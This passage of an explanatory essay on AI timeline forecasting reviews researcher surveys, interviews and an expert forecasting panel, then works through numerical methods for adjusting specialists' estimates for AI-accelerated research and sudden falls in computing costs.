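The company researchers mostly saw a clear path of small improvements leading to automated AI research. The academics were more divided, and several thought automation would require conceptual breakthroughs. Both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he described as a huge search through design choices. A company researcher thought change would be gradual and objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly start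 working.

Most of the doubts about explosive growth were technical, and participants raised such doubts in 16 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. Even human experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones in advance. Two others also thought that judging ideas would be harder than producing them.

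Computing came up in 11 interviews as a possible limit on automated research. Some participants saw this as an engineering problem that more hardware would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. In 10 interviews, participants mentioned competition for scarce computing inside companies, since chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time. Participants thought about computing mainly as something that could hold AI back.

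Field and colleagues also found social reasons for the divide. Company staff described regular discussions of self-improvement, which their leaders encouraged. Academics described a culture where people reward criticism and remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher believed that academics also feared losing their funding. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

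Company staff may be better informed, because they have watched several generations of systems improve from the inside. One former employee recalled how often arguments that progress would stop had turned out to be false. But participants pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for these companies. AI Impacts suspected the same selection effect among AGI researchers. Sceptics added that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

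Only two participants, or 8%, clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. That share is not a reliable estimate for the whole field, because most of the people invited declined, and Field and colleagues looked for people who had written or thought about the subject, so researchers who had never considered it were unlikely to be included. One author sorted the answers into themes without a second person checking the work, and the team used Claude to classify participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are better evidence of why informed researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

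### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most recent large set of forecasts comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so it isn't a sample of people who build AI systems. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests).

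*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, found that most of the forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and this happened about ten months later. The early success suggests that experts had put too much of the probability in the 2030s, though it doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

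According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute designed the questions in the panel's fourth wave to draw out forecasts about AI-driven improvements in AI, because some experts expect these to lead to an explosion of capabilities. Panel members were therefore prompted to consider self-improvement, unlike the researchers in Hanson's poll.

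The panel forecast AGI timelines again in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. AGI here meant a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

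The date of 2050 applies only if the panel comes to agree. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date for an even chance overall is between 2050 and 2065. Respondents also had to predict what other panel members would say, which is not quite the same as predicting AI. The same difficulty affects an earlier question, where the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge that AI in 2030 most closely matched a rapid scenario. This figure is easy to mistake for a 23% chance of rapid progress.

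The forecasts for software tasks are easier to compare with past trends. When the eighth wave began, the best AI system had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, or a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030, so after 2026 the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than two years.

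These figures imply that the experts expected progress to slow down, whereas self-improvement would tend to speed it up. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other, so this is only weak evidence that either group expected a slowdown. Before the wave ended, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to exceeding the forecast for 2026.

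Experts raised their expectations of AI over the preceding nine months. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance to society, the mean forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among those who answered both times. They gave an 11% chance to the top level, reserved for changes as large as the rise of humans. A take-off completed by 2040 would presumably belong there, so experts considered one unlikely but far from impossible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which dealt with catastrophes and other harms.

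### Omitted, rejected or never asked about

Few researchers dismiss self-improvement when pollsters describe it to them, but they mostly disagree about its speed. Just under half of the 299 authors thought an explosion within five years unlikely, which amounts to rejecting a fast take-off, since they had heard the argument for one. They were judging the evidence, so better evidence could change their minds.

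In most surveys, researchers give only dates, which makes it much harder to tell what they considered. The 24-year forecast of 2023 and the panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks contain no visible allowance for acceleration. The forecasters may have left it out, or they may have judged that obstacles will cancel out the help from AI. Omission is plausible for many respondents, since only 7.6% of those in the 2023 survey had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

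The surveys provide almost no evidence either way about sudden falls in computing costs. Researchers have said how much falling computing costs helped in the past and how a shortage of computing might hold back automated research, but not what they would expect if the price of computing fell tenfold.

An experiment could test whether researchers overlook these two possible causes of rapid progress when they make forecasts. Grace and colleagues already give different question wordings to randomly chosen groups, so they could ask one group to consider AI's help with research before giving a date, another to consider a sudden fall in computing costs, and a third to give a date unprompted. If the prompted groups gave clearly earlier dates, many researchers had probably been leaving these causes out. If the dates hardly changed, most had either already taken them into account or thought they would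 make little difference.

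## Why specialists may leave out the two drivers, and when that matters

Few forecasters explain how they arrive at a date, so we usually have to infer why they left something out. In 2016, Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts of human-level AI for Open Philanthropy and found that almost none gave enough detail to locate the source of a disagreement. When he changed someone's mind about part of their reasoning, such as how much weight to give past failures, their date rarely changed. Specialists may not have derived their dates from these arguments, in which case they left out the two drivers without deciding to.

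### Chip-making, economics and the software bottleneck

One possible reason is that the drivers lie outside the specialist's field. The price of computing depends on factories, electricity and investors, which a researcher in speech recognition doesn't need to study. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its review of expert forecasts, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish AI papers without being good at judging trends across the field.

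This reason fits falls in computing costs better than self-improvement, since specialists don't need to know economics to notice that AI writes part of their code. The 2023 survey showed that specialists know computing matters, but they could know this without knowing how likely its cost is to fall suddenly.

Muehlhauser reported that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to seemed to think software, not hardware, would be the main bottleneck. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for some time, he wrote, but nobody could build a tiny robot that finds its own energy outdoors and helps others build a home. Software had also improved enormously without new hardware. Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI, *When Will AI Be Created?*, gives the example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003.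 Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 in that speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

If software is the bottleneck, a specialist has a good reason to leave out a sudden fall in computing costs. But self-improvement then matters more, because automated researchers would be working on that software, so the same belief can't justify leaving out both. Muehlhauser also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate software and hardware, since deep learning owed its success to algorithms that suited graphics chips built for other purposes.

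His report lists eight disruptions that could upset a forecast. Four would slow AI down: an end to Moore's law, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, a collapse of society, and reluctance to build machines more powerful than people. The other four would speed it up: a discovery of the brain's algorithms, drugs or implants that make scientists smarter, quantum computing, and a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI.

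Neither driver is on the list, although Muehlhauser knew the argument for self-improvement well and had co-written a paper with Bostrom that relied on it. The nearest entries are smarter scientists, who would speed up AI research much as AI systems doing the research would, and quantum computers, which would lower the cost of a few special kinds of calculation. So even a generalist listing disruptions can miss the drivers, perhaps because he thinks self-improvement comes after human-level AI.

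The tipping point in incentives came first, and it worked through spending rather than through either driver. Muehlhauser later thought it might have been happening while he wrote the list in 2013. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

### Obstacles seen from close up

Researchers who work on one problem every day see what is still missing. Muehlhauser says forecasters commonly estimate the shortest possible wait by listing abilities that AI lacks, such as long-term memory or planning at several levels, and guessing how long they will take to develop. He had never seen anyone base these guesses on much more than gut feeling.

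The method goes wrong when one advance removes several obstacles at once. Before GPT-3, specialists in conversation and in programming could each have listed separate problems to solve. GPT-3 then made large gains in both fields because it was a bigger version of an earlier system.

Tomasik recalls a related effect from studying machine learning in 2007, when AI programs looked to him like "just a bunch of hacks" and neural networks like an elaborate form of ordinary statistics. He took general AI more seriously after learning from cognitive science that the brain's parts also look unimpressive up close. This is one student's recollection, but it shows how knowing the parts well can make it harder to imagine what they could do together.

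Computer chess provides better evidence. At the 1989 world computer championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 answers that MIRI lists, one was correct (1997), 13 were too early, 28 were too late and one was "never". Eleven people chose 2010 or later. Chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and Ray Kurzweil predicted the year almost exactly by extending the trend. Most of the specialists had underestimated this steady progress rather than missed a sudden acceleration.

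Specialists' cautious forecasts have sometimes been correct. For example, in a 1973 survey of computer scientists, the most common answer for when machines would have adult human intelligence was more than 50 years away.

### Feedback that leaves little trace

Specialists may also leave out self-improvement because they can't see it in past data. The blog Astral Codex Ten supposes that an AI coding tool does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and that later systems do 2%, 5% or 50%. If AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes

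1 / (1 − AI's share)

times as fast. At 1% the gain is about 1%, and at 50% research is twice as fast. Suppose that the share starts at 1% and doubles every year. After four years, AI does 16% of the work and research is only 19% faster, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise. Two years later, AI does 64% of the work and research is 2.8 times as fast.

Harder problems can hide the feedback completely. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson notes that computers made engineers much "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks also got harder. Moore's law might have slowed down without those computers, so its steady pace doesn't show whether the feedback was weak or strong.

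A possible sign that AI was speeding up AI research appeared in 2025. Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of software tasks AI can complete had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Companies were also greatly expanding reinforcement learning, so AI's help with research may not be the cause of the faster doubling. Still, the lack of such signs explains omissions from forecasts in 2012 much better than it explains omissions today.

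### Considered, but thought weak or late

The surveys and interviews showed that many specialists have thought about self-improvement and doubt that it will be fast. Others accept that AI could improve itself but expect this to start too late to change when human-level AI arrives. MIRI quotes a 2009 conversation in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that computers smarter than people could build still smarter ones, but thought "a few thousand years" a more reasonable wait for AI than several decades. If self-improvement starts only after human-level AI arrives, it can't make human-level AI arrive sooner. That assumption would also explain why the authors surveyed in 2023 expected AI to automate AI research so late.

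People who study the feedback closely have also judged it weak in the short run. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, argues that AI can speed up engineering considerably before the pace of AI progress changes much. Based on this and past trends, it gives a 6% chance that AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027, as Anthropic forecasts.

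The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model that explicitly includes the feedback. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. They calculate that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a factor of about 1.7. If that assessment is right, even people who study self-improvement full time, and whose model included it, underestimated its effect.

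The belief that software is the bottleneck best explains why specialists leave out sudden falls in computing costs. The lack of visible signs of self-improvement before about 2025 and the assumption that it starts only after human-level AI best explain why they leave out self-improvement.

### A goal 20 years away

How much an omission matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose that an expert on robotic grasping thinks a hand that can manage any object in a kitchen is 20 years away at today's pace. If the pace doubles every five years, it is 2^(t/5) times today's pace after t years. The total progress by year T equals 20 years of today's work when

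(5 / ln 2) × (2^(T/5) − 1) = 20

which gives a T of about 9.6 years. By leaving out the doubling, the expert would be more than ten years too late. A goal two years away would take about 1.8 years, so the error would be less than three months.

The doubling might also begin later, for example in year 8, when AI first becomes useful in robotics research. After eight years at the old pace, 12 years of work remain. That work takes another 7.1 years, for a total of about 15.

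| Wait at today's pace | Pace doubles every 5 years | Same, but starting in year 8 | Pace doubles every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 9.6 | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| 180 years | 23.5 | 31.2 | 90 |

The 180 years implied by Shanahan's estimate shrink to 23.5 years. This goal requires nine times as much work as the 20-year goal but takes only about two and a half times as long. Over such a long period, a forecast depends far more on the assumed pace than on the specialist's judgement of how much work is left.

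A pace that doubles every five years reaches 26 times today's after 23.5 years. The evidence on r leaves it uncertain whether AI research could keep accelerating for that long. If the pace stopped rising after ten years, at four times today's, the 180 years of work would take about 50 years.

A single fall in computing costs has a smaller effect. At recent rates of spending and software progress, a tenfold fall brings future systems forward by a little under a year, so the 20-year goal would be about 19 years away. If computing per dollar instead grew 2.1-fold every year, as it did in 1985–1995, rather than 1.5-fold, effective compute would grow 15.75-fold a year rather than 11.25-fold. If progress follows the logarithm of effective compute, progress would be 14% faster and the goal would be 17.6 years away. Cheaper computing would matter much more if it made automated researchers affordable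 for the first time.

### When the omission does little harm

In the pace-doubling example, the percentage error depends only on the ratio between the wait at today's pace and the doubling time. If the wait is a third of the doubling time, including the driver shortens the wait by about 10%. An expert can therefore ignore the driver for goals up to about 20 months away if the doubling time is five years, or nearly 17 years away if it is 50 years.

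In one short forecast, Lifland and colleagues estimate when a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Extending the recent pace without further acceleration gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. A version of their model that includes further automation gives February 2027, though part of the gap comes from a more optimistic estimate of what AI can already do. This difference of five to seven months is small for most purposes, but it might be very serious for a company preparing safety measures.

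A driver can also speed up AI research in general but do little for a particular goal. Suppose the last half of the expert's 20 years of work consists of physical trials that nobody can hurry. If the pace doubles every five years, the first half takes 6.3 years and the trials still take ten, so the total is 16.3 years instead of 9.6.

Forecasters can also reasonably leave out a driver if they state that assumption openly. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that AI able to replace the best programmers arrives in March 2027, then estimates how long it would take to reach far greater abilities. That estimate could be right even if the date is wrong. Hanson's estimate of a hundred years or more "at current rates of progress" was also conditional, but a reader who drops the condition will mistake it for a prediction that the rates will stay the same.

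### Counting the same progress twice

A forecaster should sometimes leave a driver out because the past trend already includes it. For example, the 11.25-fold yearly growth in effective compute includes a 1.5-fold gain from cheaper computing.

Suppose a forecaster extends a recent trend in AI ability, finds that a goal is ten years away, and then moves the date earlier because computing will keep getting cheaper. Multiplying the yearly growth by another 1.5 raises it to 16.9-fold and makes the goal seem only 8.6 years away. But the recent trend already includes the steady fall in costs, so the forecaster should adjust the date only if they expect costs to fall faster or more slowly than before.

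Forecasters can make the same mistake about AI's help with research. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, a goal that was four years away at the old pace is now two years away. A forecaster who measures the new pace and then halves the wait again because AI speeds up research gets one year, counting the same help twice. Only help beyond what AI already provides could justify a forecast of less than two years.

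How much a forecaster should add for the two drivers depends on which trend they start from. Going from two-hour tasks to month-long ones, at 167 working hours a month, takes 6.4 doublings in task length. That would take 3.7 years at Greenblatt's historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, or 2.4 years at the 2025 rate of one every 135 days. The faster rate already includes whatever help AI gave in 2025. Redwood Research argues that the existing trend also reflects some substantial advances, and estimates that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen about once every ten years.

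Even steady progress depends on growing staff and computing, because ideas get harder to find. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubles the pace of progress, researchers use up the easier ideas faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Anyone who projects a permanently doubled pace has therefore already assumed a growing contribution from AI. If companies stopped hiring, some of AI's help would only replace the people they would otherwise have hired.

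### Simple extrapolation and known changes

Forecasters have a good reason to leave speculative mechanisms out altogether. Muehlhauser cites a 2012 study by Mullins, the most exhaustive review of old technology forecasts he had seen. It suggests that extending measured trends is usually more accurate than expert judgement or any other method. According to MIRI, Philip Tetlock also found simple extrapolation hard to beat when he studied pundits' political predictions.

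More elaborate models need numbers that nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project used to base its predictions of when AI could replace a company's programmers on the length of the tasks AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long those tasks would need to be, or whether any length would be enough. People also disagree about whether task lengths will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the forecast enormously. Lifland et al. now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

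Measurements of the trend itself have changed their forecasts a good deal. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI replacing programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), one of the main reasons was that he now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

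Extrapolation fails, however, when an input that drove the trend starts to change in a new way. A long average then hides the change. If the pace of progress doubled two years ago, the average pace over twenty years is only 10% higher:

(18 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 20 = 1.1

A forecaster who knows why the pace changed can give more weight to the last two years, which would otherwise be hard to tell from a lucky streak.

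In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls that in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

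His experience partly supports simple extrapolation, because extending the faster trend would have given better forecasts without any theory of self-improvement. But he had to choose which trend to extend, and knowing what was happening to the inputs could have helped.

### What specialists know, and how others go wrong

Specialists know things about a task that general trends don't show. An expert on robotic grasping can judge how much of the remaining work needs physical trials, whether a laboratory test resembles a real kitchen, and whether progress is limited by computing, data or ideas. In Tomasik's experience with machine learning, the data mattered more than the algorithm. He also quotes Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher never saw the choice between reasonable designs make a huge difference. Such experience is evidence against a sudden leap from one insight, but it can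 go out of date, as the Transformer's large advantage over the LSTM shows.

Generalists can make the opposite mistake and treat success at one task as a sign of general ability. I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" ultraintelligent machines, as MIRI notes. Chess programs passed that level in the 1990s but could do little besides play chess.

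A generalist can also include everything that would speed AI up in a forecast and forget what would slow it down. Half of Muehlhauser's disruptions would delay AI, and several have become easier to imagine since 2016. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably become able to replace a company's researchers in 2027, but they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Staff at AI companies see new systems first, but 80,000 Hours warns that the companies' leaders are unusually optimistic about AI and have money to raise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Redwood Research thought this hadn't happened by then, and Anthropic reported that AI's share of its own code passed 90% about a year later. Todd found that events company leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months,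 so their forecasts were too early but still fairly good.

The errors don't all follow this pattern. Todd found that superforecasters, who are generalists, underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Companies can also underrate their own systems, as METR thought Anthropic might have done with its July models.

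### Combining a specialist's estimate with the drivers

A forecaster can use the specialist's knowledge without relying on their view of computing prices or automated research. MIRI repeats the common advice to split an uncertain question into parts and estimate each separately. Here, the specialist estimates how much work is left, and other people estimate how fast it will get done.

In the kitchen robot example, suppose we want the chance that researchers will succeed within 15 years. The grasping expert gives a range because a single number would leave out too much. Hanson argued in his conversation with AI Impacts that people are consistently overconfident about distant, abstract events. The figures below are made up to show the method.

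| Years of work at today's pace | Chance that this much work is enough |
|---|---|
| 15 | 35% |
| 18 | 45% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 23 | 55% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 53 | 81% |

Someone who follows AI research as a whole then estimates the probabilities of different amounts of further speed-up, leaving out any help from AI that today's pace already includes. For each amount, we calculate how much work researchers would do in 15 years and look up the chance of success in the expert's table.

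| Further acceleration | Probability | Work done in 15 years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15 years' worth | 35% |
| Doubling every 5 years from year 8 | 35% | 20 years' worth | 50% |
| Doubling every 5 years from now | 25% | 50 years' worth | 80% |

The overall chance is the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities:

0.40 × 35% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.25 × 80% = 51.5%

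For the cost of computing, we need to know how much a sudden fall would help with this particular task. Suppose that the expert thinks a tenfold fall would save three years of work. Suppose also that the chance of one is 1% a year, or about 14% over 15 years, not counting cheaper chips designed by AI, which belong under self-improvement. Adding three years to the work done in each case gives 18, 23 and 53, and the weighted chance of success becomes 57.5%. Combining the two gives

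0.86 × 51.5% + 0.14 × 57.5% ≈ 52%

The expert's 35% has risen to 52%, and less than one percentage point of the increase comes from the possible fall in computing costs. Even that figure is slightly too high, because a fall in year 14 would come too late to save three years.

A sceptic could put 55% on no further acceleration and only 10% on acceleration from now. This would give 45% before any fall in costs, still well above the expert's figure. We should also allow for delays. If we move 15 percentage points from no further acceleration to a case where the pace halves, and the expert gives a 10% chance that seven and a half years of work is enough, the original 51.5% drops to about 48%.

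Over two years, the same method gives almost no change. If acceleration began now, it would produce 2.3 years of work instead of two, and the other two possibilities would make no difference.

When forecasters disagree about a probability, the method of averaging their answers can affect the result more than the rest of the calculation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares two methods on forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers, is about 1%. The geometric mean makes sense only if we trust the forecaster who said 0.1% to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. For a driver as uncertain as self-improvement, the ordinary average seems safer.

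The probabilities should change as evidence arrives. If acceleration had begun immediately, the pace after two years would be about 1.3 times today's. Suppose that we then measure a speed-up of that size, and that our measurements would show one 60% of the time if the acceleration were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. The probability that it began immediately rises from 25% to

(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.15) ≈ 57%

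We would also ask the expert again how much work is left, since two years of trials may have revealed unexpected obstacles.
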